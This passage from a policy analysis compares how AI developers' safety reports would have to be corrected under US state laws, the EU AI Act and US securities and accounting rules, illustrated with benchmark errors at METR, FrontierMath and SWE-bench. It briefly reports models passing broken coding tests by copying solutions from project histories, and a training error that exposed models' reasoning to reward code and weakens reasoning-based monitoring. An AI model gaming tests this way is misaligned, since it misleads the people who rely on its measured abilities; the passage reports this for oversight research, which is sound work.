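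An audit of this kind could expose a wrong safety report, but the Act doesn't guarantee it. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which allows a developer to leave an honest error uncorrected. An auditor who found such an error would most naturally mention it in the assessment of internal controls, as evidence that the developer's checks don't work. The developer would then have to publish the auditor's findings, but the Act wouldn't require it to amend the original report. Because audits happen only once a year, many months could pass before anyone outside the company heard about the error.

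A smaller provision in the Illinois law may help outsiders more. It requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about a model easier to verify. Outsiders could then compare versions automatically, without relying, as Fortune did for the GPT-6 Astra figures, on a web archive having saved the right page. But none of the three laws requires developers to keep old versions online, so outsiders would still have to save their own copies.

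### California's rules for auditors

California dropped audits from SB 53, then enacted two laws in September 2026 that regulate the auditors. Neither requires a developer to correct a report.

The first law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing them, and must consider material misrepresentations in an audit report among the grounds for doing so. But the law states that no developer has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes the scheme as voluntary.

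The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit after that date without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls or processes a developer needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. This gives auditors a reason to be careful, as accountants have. But California does not yet require anyone to commission a covered audit.

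### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms to health, safety, security or society) and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

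Under the Code, a company gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the company considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include a change in the model's abilities, a serious incident, and any development suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate, so the duty also covers a report that was wrong from the start.

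The Code sets several time limits:

- **After discovering a problem:** the company must update the Model Report within a reasonable time.
- **After confirming the update:** it has five business days to give the AI Office the new version.
- **Before a deliberate change to the model:** if the change makes an update necessary, the company must finish the update before it releases the change.
- **Every six months:** it must send an updated report on its most capable models, unless an exception applies.

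The six-monthly update has an exception for models whose abilities, tendencies and uses have not changed since the last report. A company that relied only on the regular schedule could therefore miss an old error in the report on an unchanged model. The general duty to update still applies, but it depends on the company noticing that something is wrong.

An updated Model Report must include a changelog with the date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. This is more than Anthropic's changelogs usually give. But the report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and companies have to publish a summary of it and its updates only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act itself also requires providers to keep documentation up to date for businesses that build on the model, including what they need to understand its abilities and limitations.

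The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on these models, or that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers therefore can't be fined for honest and careful mistakes, much as in California, but the maximum fines are very different. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's reported annual rate when Gallagher wrote in 2026, 3% would be $600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

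### Correcting and updating under US securities law

US securities law treats a statement that was wrong when made differently from one that was right but later went out of date. In the earlier example, the developer reported a hacking score of 12 that should have been 45, so the statement was wrong when made. If 12 had been right and new software later raised the same model's score to 45, the statement would have gone out of date. Courts broadly accept that a company has a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when made, but they disagree about whether it must update one that has gone out of date.

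*Backman v. Polaroid* (1990) is a leading case on both duties. Polaroid had told shareholders that its instant home-movie system was hurting profits, and some of them argued that it should have revealed how badly the product was doing. A federal appeals court in Boston accepted that a company must correct an earlier statement if it learns that the statement was misleading when made. But Polaroid's statement had been accurate, so the court threw out the jury's verdict for the shareholders. The court also accepted that a company might have a duty to update some forward-looking statements.

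In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), an appeals court in Chicago described a duty to correct that closely fits an honest safety report. If a company makes a statement about the past that it believes, and later information shows the statement was wrong when made, the company must correct it within a reasonable time. The court rejected a duty to update statements because of later events. It applied this distinction strictly in a 2001 case against Abbott Laboratories, which received a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration about a week after filing its annual report. The court held that Abbott had nothing to correct, since the letter did not exist when the company filed.

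Other courts have been more willing to require updates. In *Time Warner* (1993), the federal appeals court in New York held that a company that had publicised one plan for reducing its debt might have to disclose that it was seriously considering another. In *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let investors sue a company that had published a debt target while planning a purchase that would push its debt above that target. A comparable case in AI might involve a developer that tells investors it will pause training under certain conditions and then secretly decides not to.

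The Supreme Court has not settled the dispute. It held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main provision against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. The ruling did not address the duties to correct and update. Both duties arise from something the company has already said, so a developer that has published a detailed safety report is in a weaker legal position than one that published nothing.

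These duties apply only when the error is material to an investor and the company made the statement in a way that investors could be expected to rely on. A mistake about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack might alarm governments but barely affect Alphabet's share price, because Alphabet makes most of its money elsewhere.

Pao and colleagues show how a safety report could still become evidence in an investors' lawsuit. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued, and the court compared that account with what Cruise had to report to regulators. In March 2025 it let important parts of the case go ahead.

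The same court dismissed complaints about calling the cars "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. It allowed the complaint about "Level 4 autonomy" because an engineering standard defines that term. The thresholds in AI frameworks might work the same way. A company that tells investors its model is below "High" for cybersecurity, rather than just that it is safe, has made a specific claim that a court can check against the company's own published definition.

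### Which developers are listed

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed on US stock exchanges. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started as private companies. The reporting rules for public companies apply to a private developer only after it or a parent company registers its securities with the SEC. A company can first submit a draft for confidential review, and it doesn't have to make the documents public until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. A company may therefore be planning to list even if it has made no public filing.

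Going public would change less about safety reports than it might seem, because the federal ban on securities fraud already applies when a private company sells shares to investors. A public offering makes the company strictly liable for material misstatements in its registration documents, so buyers don't have to prove that it intended to deceive them. After the offering, the company has to file regular reports, and thousands of shareholders can sue together much more easily.

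Even if an AI company listed its shares, it would not have to file a non-reliance notice after discovering that the central conclusion of a safety report was false, because Item 4.02 of Form 8-K covers only financial statements. The form also has an item for "other events" that a company thinks investors would want to know about, but using it is optional.

### One error under every law

The laws are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a large developer publishes the hacking score of 12 in January 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force, and concludes that its model is below the framework's threshold of 40. In July it discovers that its tool was broken and the true score is 45. The developer took reasonable care over the original report, made no promise about corrections in its framework, and has not changed the model.

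| Law | Must it correct the report? | Deadline | Who would receive the correction? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | None | Nobody | None for staying silent; $1 million for a new false statement |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None | Nobody | None for staying silent; $1 million for a new false statement, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, though an auditor may mention the error | None | Nobody, unless it appears in the published audit | As in New York |
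| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, if it signed the Code | Reasonable time to update, then five business days | AI Office; the public only in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if it breaks the Act |
| US securities law | Yes, if the error is material to investors who could be expected to rely on the report | Reasonable time | Investors | Damages and SEC penalties, with no single cap |

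In the three states, the developer has to stop repeating the old claim but can otherwise stay silent. Its next model will need a new report, which doesn't have to mention the old one. If the developer reassesses the risk from using the model inside the company, it must send each state a summary, normally within three months. State officials would then know about the problem, but the summaries are confidential.

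In the EU, whether the developer has to update its Model Report depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 40, a score of 45 undermines the argument that the model is below it, so the developer has to update the report. If the threshold were 60, the argument would still hold and the developer could reasonably decide that no update was necessary, even though the published score was wrong by 33 points. Researchers who had used the score to compare models would not be told.

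### Enforcement so far

Gallagher draws on the work of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, to describe several alleged breaches, but mentions no fine or lawsuit over any of them. The alleged breach most relevant to SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not shown to be sufficient. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed and thought the wording was clear.

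The same month, Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said Google had run additional ones. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects Deep Think had been running on that newer model. If so, the public had been using a new model while Google pointed to a report on its predecessor.

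The complaint against xAI involves a clearer number. In August 2025 the company promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty, and a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have used it against that release.

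## Deciding whether an earlier report was wrong and whether the error matters

Some of the disputes described above, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, were about whether the developer had done anything wrong. Before accountants consider a correction, they decide whether the earlier statements contained an error, and then whether the error was material. These are separate questions, because a company can properly revise a figure by 40% without having made an error, and some errors hardly change any figure.

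### Errors and changed estimates

ASC 250, the US accounting standard on changes and corrections, separates errors from changed estimates. An error is a mistake in applying the rules or using the facts that the company had when it prepared its statements. The definition Munter quotes covers disclosures as well as measurements, so a false sentence can be an error, as can a false number. A changed estimate comes from new information. A company corrects an error by revising the earlier figures, but it applies a changed estimate only to current and later ones.

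Suppose a company buys a machine for $60,000 and expects it to last ten years, so it charges $6,000 a year against profit. After four years it starts running the machine at night, and its engineers now expect only four more years of use. The company spreads the remaining $36,000 over those years, at $9,000 a year, and doesn't change the accounts for the first four. But suppose instead that the machine's manual had always given a life of eight years and nobody had read it. The charge should have been $7,500 a year from the start. The company made an error of $1,500 a year, or $6,000 over four years, and it has to consider correcting the old accounts.

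When companies change their accounting methods, they usually recalculate earlier years so that readers can compare them, without admitting a mistake. But a switch from an unacceptable method to an acceptable one counts as the correction of an error, according to the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006).

These distinctions work for most faults in a safety report.

| Fault | Example | Is it an error? |
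|---|---|---|
| Reporting slip | Someone types 12 instead of 45 | Yes |
| Broken test | A wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures | Yes, even if the developer did not write the test |
| Contaminated test | The model saw the answers during training | Yes, if the report presents the score as a result on unfamiliar problems |
| Wrong checkpoint | The developer tests an early version and releases a more capable one | Yes, unless the report makes this clear |
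| Failure to draw out full ability | Better tools raise the same model's score | Disputed |
| False statement about process | The developer red-teamed one component but claims to have covered the whole system | Yes |
| Omitted result | The report leaves out a break-in that happened during testing | Yes, if the result belonged in the report |
| Knowledge nobody had | A later trial shows that the model helps novices less than the developer feared | No, it is a changed estimate |

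Disputed cases are common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group gave models better tools and higher limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly even though the models had not changed. One could call the old scores errors because the testers missed an ability the models already had, or accurate records of what the models did with the old tools, since no tester can try every possible tool.

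A mining company has a similar problem when new drilling finds more ore. The ore was always in the ground, but accountants treat the higher figure as a changed estimate if the company made proper use of what it knew before. The same approach seems right for AI. A low score was an oversight if the developer already had a better testing method or other testers commonly used one, but if somebody invented the method later, the new score is a changed estimate.

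Whether the original report was wrong also depends on its wording. "The model completed 12 of 100 tasks with these tools" is still true after someone finds better tools, whereas "the model cannot carry out most of these attacks" is not.

Omitted results are harder to judge. Anthropic left a break-in out of the Opus 4.6 system card because nobody there had noticed it yet. The transcript already existed, so under the accounting definition the omission looks like an oversight of an existing fact. Calling the card wrong does not imply that anyone was careless, and a regulator can consider the developer's effort when it sets a penalty. The definition is therefore less harsh than it may seem, given how many transcripts a developer has to search.

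A more serious difficulty is that no common standard lists what a safety report must contain. Accountants can check financial statements against required disclosures, but a developer that leaves an awkward test out of a safety report can reply that it never promised to include it.

Accounting's treatment of changed estimates also fits safety reports badly. Applying a changed estimate only to later figures works for a company because it publishes new accounts every quarter, but an AI developer may never publish another report on the same model. OpenAI, for example, put its revised risk level for GPT-5 in an appendix on another model. So a changed estimate should still be able to trigger an update, even if the earlier report contained no error.

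### How one mistake reaches many reports

Developers share many tests, and a fault in a shared test can make dozens of reports wrong at once. METR's time horizons illustrate this. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers. METR tends to prioritize models whose measurements people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

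METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and fits a curve to the results. For a task that would take a human *t* hours, the model's predicted chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the model's chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The steepness of the curve, β, is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the results.

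Until 3 March 2026 the software also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to prevent extreme results, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the model's horizon too long. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the horizon too short. METR called the penalty a mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) and reported that fixing it had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

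This was an error in the accounting sense. METR had all the data it needed and processed them wrongly. But several choices that METR considers reasonable could have changed the results by more:

- **A different curve** would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
- **Leaving out the public tasks** would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most other models' horizons would change by 5–10%.
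- **Allowing for noise in the human times** might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

None of these choices is an error, because competent researchers could choose either way. The size of a revision is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone made a mistake. METR had also changed its method a few weeks earlier, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, which narrowed the range of uncertainty. METR kept the old series on its website, much as a company shows its figures under both an old and a new method.

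A developer's statement can also affect an outsider's measurement. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a few public research tasks, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks, and the model did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR was probably right to accept the answer, but it still relied partly on Anthropic's word, and Anthropic had already corrected a similar statement about training Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1.

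METR recorded the March correction on its tracker in one line: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Because METR can correct only its own page, anyone who had copied an old time horizon into a safety report would have had to notice that line, look up the new value and amend the report themselves.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had a much higher rate of errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. It kept the old version available.

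Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The old scores had therefore understated what models could do. This would hardly have misled a reader who wanted to know which model was best at mathematics, but it could have misled one who wanted to know whether a model had reached a fixed level of ability. If a safety report relied on a test with the same kind of fault, the developer might wrongly conclude that its model was below a threshold.

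SWE-bench Verified had errors in both directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 of the test's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of the whole set was therefore faulty, whereas Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The test often rejected correct work. One task required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned.

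These faults made scores too low, but leaked answers made them too high. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 amounts to six or seven tasks, far fewer than the 82 faulty ones, so the test cannot show which model is better at programming.

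OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted it to help ground discussions of safety, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

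The best models had been scoring 80.3% on those tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so the best models must have passed some of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete work. Another is that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the coding test because of this copying.

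Coding scores can affect a risk conclusion. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described software engineering as a key component of OpenAI's "Medium" risk level for autonomous models. The company acknowledged in the later audit that faulty tests can misrepresent a model's safety case, the developer's argument that the model is safe enough.

An error can be material even if every developer made it. Munter rejected listed companies' argument that an error was immaterial because everyone made it. A widely shared mistake may show that a company did not mean to deceive anyone, but lack of intent is not evidence that the error was unimportant to readers.

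### The 5% rule and its exceptions

A company that finds an error has to judge whether the error is material. Many accountants start with a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% of the relevant item, such as profit, is probably immaterial. The SEC staff's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this only as a first step, and says that relying on a percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". It follows the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of information.

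FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* describes the abuse that prompted the bulletin. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors just within a percentage limit and then said they were too small to matter. The staff replied that such errors could well be material. Managers who deliberately adjust a figure presumably think investors will care about it.

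An accidental error can also be material even if it is small. Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue loses $1 million but reports a profit of $1 million. The error is only 0.2% of revenue, but it hides a loss. The staff listed nine such considerations, and most have a fairly natural counterpart in a safety report. The counterparts in this table are suggestions that no regulator has adopted.

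| Reason a small accounting error may be material | Possible counterpart in a safety report |
|---|---|
| The company could have measured the item precisely | The developer miscounted completed tasks |
| It hides a change in earnings or another trend | It makes a sharp rise in hacking ability look gradual |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | It hides a failure to meet an announced safety target |
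| It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | It moves a score across a risk threshold |
| It concerns an important part of the business | It concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| It affects compliance with regulations | It affects compliance with SB 53 or the developer's framework |
| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | It affects a promise to a customer or government |
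| It increases managers' pay | It lets staff meet a launch target tied to a bonus |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | It conceals a break-in during testing |

A company may have to correct an error even if it is immaterial. US companies must keep reasonably accurate books, and the SEC's staff thought it was unlikely to be reasonable to leave a known error uncorrected when fixing it would involve little cost or delay. An AI developer can fix a number on a web page in minutes, so it should correct even trivial errors once it knows about them, and use materiality to decide how prominently to warn readers.

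### One $100 error and four outcomes

The size of an error also depends on how a company measures it. In the SEC's example of a little r restatement, a yearly error of $20 had grown into a $100 error in the company's liabilities by the end of year five. There are two common ways to measure this:

- **Rollover:** count only the error that arose this year, which is $20.
- **Iron curtain:** count everything that is wrong on the balance sheet at the end of the year, which is $100.

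A company that uses only the rollover method can leave the false liability in place indefinitely, because $20 never looks important. SEC staff knew of companies that had let such amounts build up until removing them would have distorted a year's profit. Some of these companies argued that the false amount should stay on the books forever.

A company that uses only the iron curtain method removes the $100 in year five, which raises that year's profit by $80 that belongs to earlier years. The company does not count this $80 as an error. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting expert, told CFO, a finance magazine, that neither method is always more satisfying. Since November 2006 the SEC's staff have expected companies to use both methods and adjust their accounts if either shows a material error.

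The correction then depends on what matters to readers of the year-five accounts. Suppose the $20 error was immaterial in each earlier year, and the company has already considered the qualitative factors.

| Smallest error that would be material in year 5 | Is the $100 material? | Would the $80 distortion be material? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | No | No | Bulletin 108 requires none |
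| $90 | Yes | No | Remove the whole $100 in year 5 |
| $50 | Yes | Yes | Revise years 1–4 in the next report, as a little r restatement |

The same bookkeeping mistake could lead to a fourth outcome if one of the earlier years was unusual. Suppose the company actually earned $10 in year two, but the $20 error turned this into a reported loss of $10. The error could then be material to year two, in which case the company would need a Big R restatement.

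### How managers use their discretion

These judgments leave managers plenty of room to reach the answer they want. If they decide an error was material to earlier accounts, the company has to withdraw those accounts, its share price may fall, and executives may lose pay. In his 2022 statement, Munter warned that some companies' analyses seemed biased towards finding errors immaterial.

Munter described several arguments that the SEC's staff had heard and rejected. Some companies said that investors do not use certain parts of the accounts, or no longer care about old ones. Others said that one error cancelled out another. Bulletin 99 explains why qualitative factors may make a small error material, but companies often used such factors to argue that a large error was not. Munter thought this became harder to justify as the error grew.

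Accounting research on the analyses that managers gave the SEC supports his concern. In most of the cases reviewed, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large margin and in several periods. They usually admitted this, and often said that earnings had been abnormally low. The researchers found 17–26% of those claims suspect, but the SEC had challenged none of them.

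This suggests generous judgments more than dishonesty. A fixed percentage threshold can mislead in a year when profit is close to zero. If a company normally earns $100 million but earns $1 million in a bad year, a $100,000 error is 10% of that year's profit and may still be unimportant. But an outsider can rarely tell whether a company is making this argument because it is sensible or because it is convenient.

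Munter's statement may not have made the judgment much easier. In *Coming to Terms with Materiality Judgments for SEC Financial Statements* (2022), the law firm Akin Gump considered it a useful reminder but found no new insight into how a reasonable investor thinks.

AI developers have similar incentives, and no auditor has to evaluate their judgment. A developer could argue that nobody makes decisions based on a particular test, or that a newer model has replaced the one in the report. Munter's reasoning is a fairly good reply to both points. The developer had little reason to publish the score if the test was irrelevant. People may keep using an old model long after its successor appears, and they may also use the old report to judge how fast models are improving.

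### A materiality question for safety reports

A developer could treat an error as material if the correct information would have changed a risk conclusion, a safeguard, a release decision or a reader's reliance on the report.

Anthropic's correction of the BrowseComp score for Opus 4.6, from 83.97% to 83.73%, was clearly minor. Anthropic's decision to release the model did not depend on a quarter of a point in a web-search test, and the error would not have misled a reader comparing models by much. The test has roughly 1,250 questions, so the choice of questions alone would typically move a score near 84% by about one point. Because the correction is only a quarter of that, a dated changelog entry is enough.

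The same 0.24 points could be material in other circumstances. If a framework required stronger safeguards at a score of 83.8%, the correction would move the model across the threshold. The error would also matter if staff had knowingly kept the three bad answers to beat a rival, because readers would then have reason to doubt the other scores.

Anthropic's false statement that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles is harder to judge. A percentage rule can't be applied because the error was in a sentence. The correct information would probably not have changed Anthropic's risk conclusion, its safeguards or its decision to release the model, since the puzzles do not measure a dangerous ability. But the error was material to readers who had relied on the public test scores as evidence that the model could solve unfamiliar puzzles, because they could no longer do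 so once they knew that Anthropic had trained it on the public test puzzles.

The larger training error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which let reward code see the models' reasoning, was more important. Anthropic might well have made the same release decision, since its argument for safety relied little on that reasoning. But a customer who monitored Opus 4.6 by reading its reasoning would have wanted to know about the error. Under the proposed question, the error is clearly material, although nobody can express it as a change in a score.

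It would be better to ask whether the correct information *could reasonably* have changed the decision to release the model than whether it would have. A developer can nearly always say that it would have released the model anyway, and nobody outside can check. Asking what could reasonably have changed the decision is also closer to accounting practice, where an error can be material if it would probably have influenced a reasonable reader's judgment, even if that reader would still have bought the shares.

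The other weakness is that "a reader's reliance" could cover almost anything. A specialist may care about a tiny change in test settings, but if every such change required a prominent warning, people would stop reading the warnings. One way to limit this is to count only readers whom the developer could expect to act on the statement, and only uses that the developer invited. For example, a developer that publishes a table comparing its model with its rivals' models invites readers to make those comparisons, but not to treat a web-search score as a measure of biological risk.

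METR's correction is a borderline case of materiality. The range of uncertainty around each horizon often extends to half or double the estimate, so a value 20% lower was already plausible for any one model. The effect on the trend was more serious, because the mistake tended to lengthen the best models' horizons and shorten the weakest ones'. A horizon that falls by 20% after correction was 25% too long before, or about a third of a doubling. Someone using the old figures to predict when models would reach a certain horizon would therefore have named a date too early by at least about a third of the doubling time. The correction was material for that reader but might not have been for a customer choosing between two models.

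### Small errors that add up

The SEC's staff told companies to consider each error separately and then all of them together. Suppose a model scores 34 on a hacking test, against a threshold of 40. The developer later finds three unrelated errors, each of which lowered the score by 3 points. Correcting any one of them would raise the score to 37, still below the threshold, but correcting all three raises it to 43. A developer that judged each error separately as it was found would call all three immaterial.

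A small total can also hide large errors that cancel out. If a company overstates revenue and expenses by the same large amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still materially wrong. The chemical company H.B. Fuller applied Bulletin 108 and reported a net adjustment of only $351,000, but AAO Weblog (2007), an accounting blog, pointed out that this figure combined several separate adjustments.

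Correcting only one of two offsetting errors can make a report less accurate. In another example from the SEC's staff, a company records $110 of this year's sales in last year's accounts, and $50 of next year's sales in this year's. This year's revenue is therefore $60 too low. If the company removes the $50 but doesn't add back the $110, this year's revenue becomes $110 too low.

The same thing could happen to a benchmark with both of SWE-bench Verified's faults. Suppose a model can really solve 60 of 100 tasks. Broken tests reject 10 of its correct answers, while leaked solutions let it pass 8 tasks that it could not otherwise solve. It scores 58, which is close to 60 only because the two errors nearly cancel. If the developer stops counting the 8 passes that came from leaked solutions but leaves the broken tests alone, the score falls to 50, which is less accurate than the original even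 though the developer corrected a real error.

Errors can also build up from one model to the next. Developers often assess a new model by comparing it with an older one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.6. This saves work, but any mistake in the old conclusion carries over into the new one.

Suppose each report starts from the previous model's published score and misses 3 points of the latest improvement. By the fifth model, the published score is 30 but the true score is 45, which is above the threshold of 40. A developer using the rollover method would count only the latest 3-point error and do nothing. With the iron curtain method, it would count all 15 points and realise that its risk conclusion was wrong. To find the full error, the developer would occasionally have to test a model, in this case the fifth, from scratch instead of starting from the previous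 model's score.

Repeated training errors, such as letting reward code see a model's reasoning, are harder to add up than accounting errors. An accountant can find an accumulated $100 error by checking what the company owes. Nobody has an equally direct way to measure how much small training errors have together changed a model's willingness to reveal its intentions.

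## Warning readers and reissuing the report

A listed company has four business days to warn investors not to rely on accounts it has found unreliable, and it usually has to do this before it has the correct figures. An AI developer could copy most of this procedure, but it would also have to decide whether people should keep using the model while the safety report is being corrected.

### What Item 4.02 requires

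The company's board, a committee of the board, or officers authorized to act without the board decide whether to warn investors. The four days start when they conclude that investors should no longer rely on the accounts, not when someone first finds the error. Item 4.02 sets no limit on how long the company may investigate before reaching that conclusion.

The notice can be short. Under the SEC's rule, the company gives the date it concluded that the statements were unreliable, identifies those statements and the periods they cover, and briefly describes the facts as far as it knows them. It also states whether its audit committee, board or officers have discussed the matter with the outside auditor.

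Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a grain trader, published such a notice in November 2024. ADM's *Non Reliance of Financial Report Form 8 K* (2024) says the board concluded on 4 November that three filings were unreliable: the annual report for 2023 and the first two quarterly reports for 2024. ADM had counted some sales within a single division as sales between divisions. It expected no material change to its overall profit or balance sheet. Managers and the head of the audit committee had discussed the matter with the auditor, Ernst & Young. The notice was public by 5 November and contained no corrected figures.

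If the auditor reaches the conclusion first and tells the company to stop people relying on an earlier audit report, the four days run from that advice. The company must describe in its notice what the auditor told it, and give the auditor a copy by the day it files. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account. The company must publish the letter within two business days of receiving it, so investors can see any disagreement.

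A company must issue the warning on Form 8-K, not only in its next quarterly report, as SEC staff (2008) confirmed. The SEC chose a specific form partly so that investors would know where to look. The staff also said that no warning is needed if the accounts themselves are right and the error appears only in their computer-readable copy, though the company must still correct that file.

The SEC recognised that four days is a short time for a difficult judgment. If a company reaches the conclusion itself and files late, it still breaks the filing rule, but the lateness alone does not count as securities fraud. This protection lasts until the next regular report is due. It does not cover false statements in the notice, or a company whose auditor had already told it to act.

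### What the auditor must do

An auditor has no duty to keep checking a set of accounts after it signs its report. But under the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, it must act if it later learns of facts that it would have investigated had it known of them during the audit. It first checks whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed when it signed. It then considers whether the facts would have changed its report, and whether they would matter to anyone who is still relying on the accounts or is likely to. The auditor also considers how much time has passed, because people are less likely to be relying on old accounts.

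If the answers are yes, the auditor advises the company to tell those people. How the company should tell them depends on how soon it can work out the effect of the error.

| Situation | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| It can work out the effect promptly | Issue revised accounts with a revised audit report |
| Its next audited accounts are about to come out | Put the correction in those accounts |
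| It needs a prolonged investigation, and a revision looks necessary | Tell people now to stop relying on the old accounts, and issue revised ones later |

The last row shows why the warning often comes before the corrected figures. A company may learn from a single false invoice that its profit is wrong, but have to check thousands to work out the correct profit. If it waited until then to warn investors, more of them would rely on the wrong figures. An early warning also has a drawback, because investors may assume the worst until the new figures arrive.

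If a company refuses to warn anyone, the auditor notifies every director that it will act itself. Unless its lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor then tells the company to stop associating the audit report with the accounts, and warns regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the report not to rely on it. The auditor usually doesn't know who the shareholders are, so in practice it asks the SEC and the stock exchange to spread the warning.

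The auditor should keep to the facts and avoid comments on anyone's motives. If the company has blocked the auditor's investigation, the auditor can simply disclose that it has received information the company would not help it check, and that its report is unreliable if the information is true. It should disclose this only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading.

A company can't end these duties by changing auditors. According to PCAOB's *AI 22*, an auditor must still investigate after it resigns or the company dismisses it.

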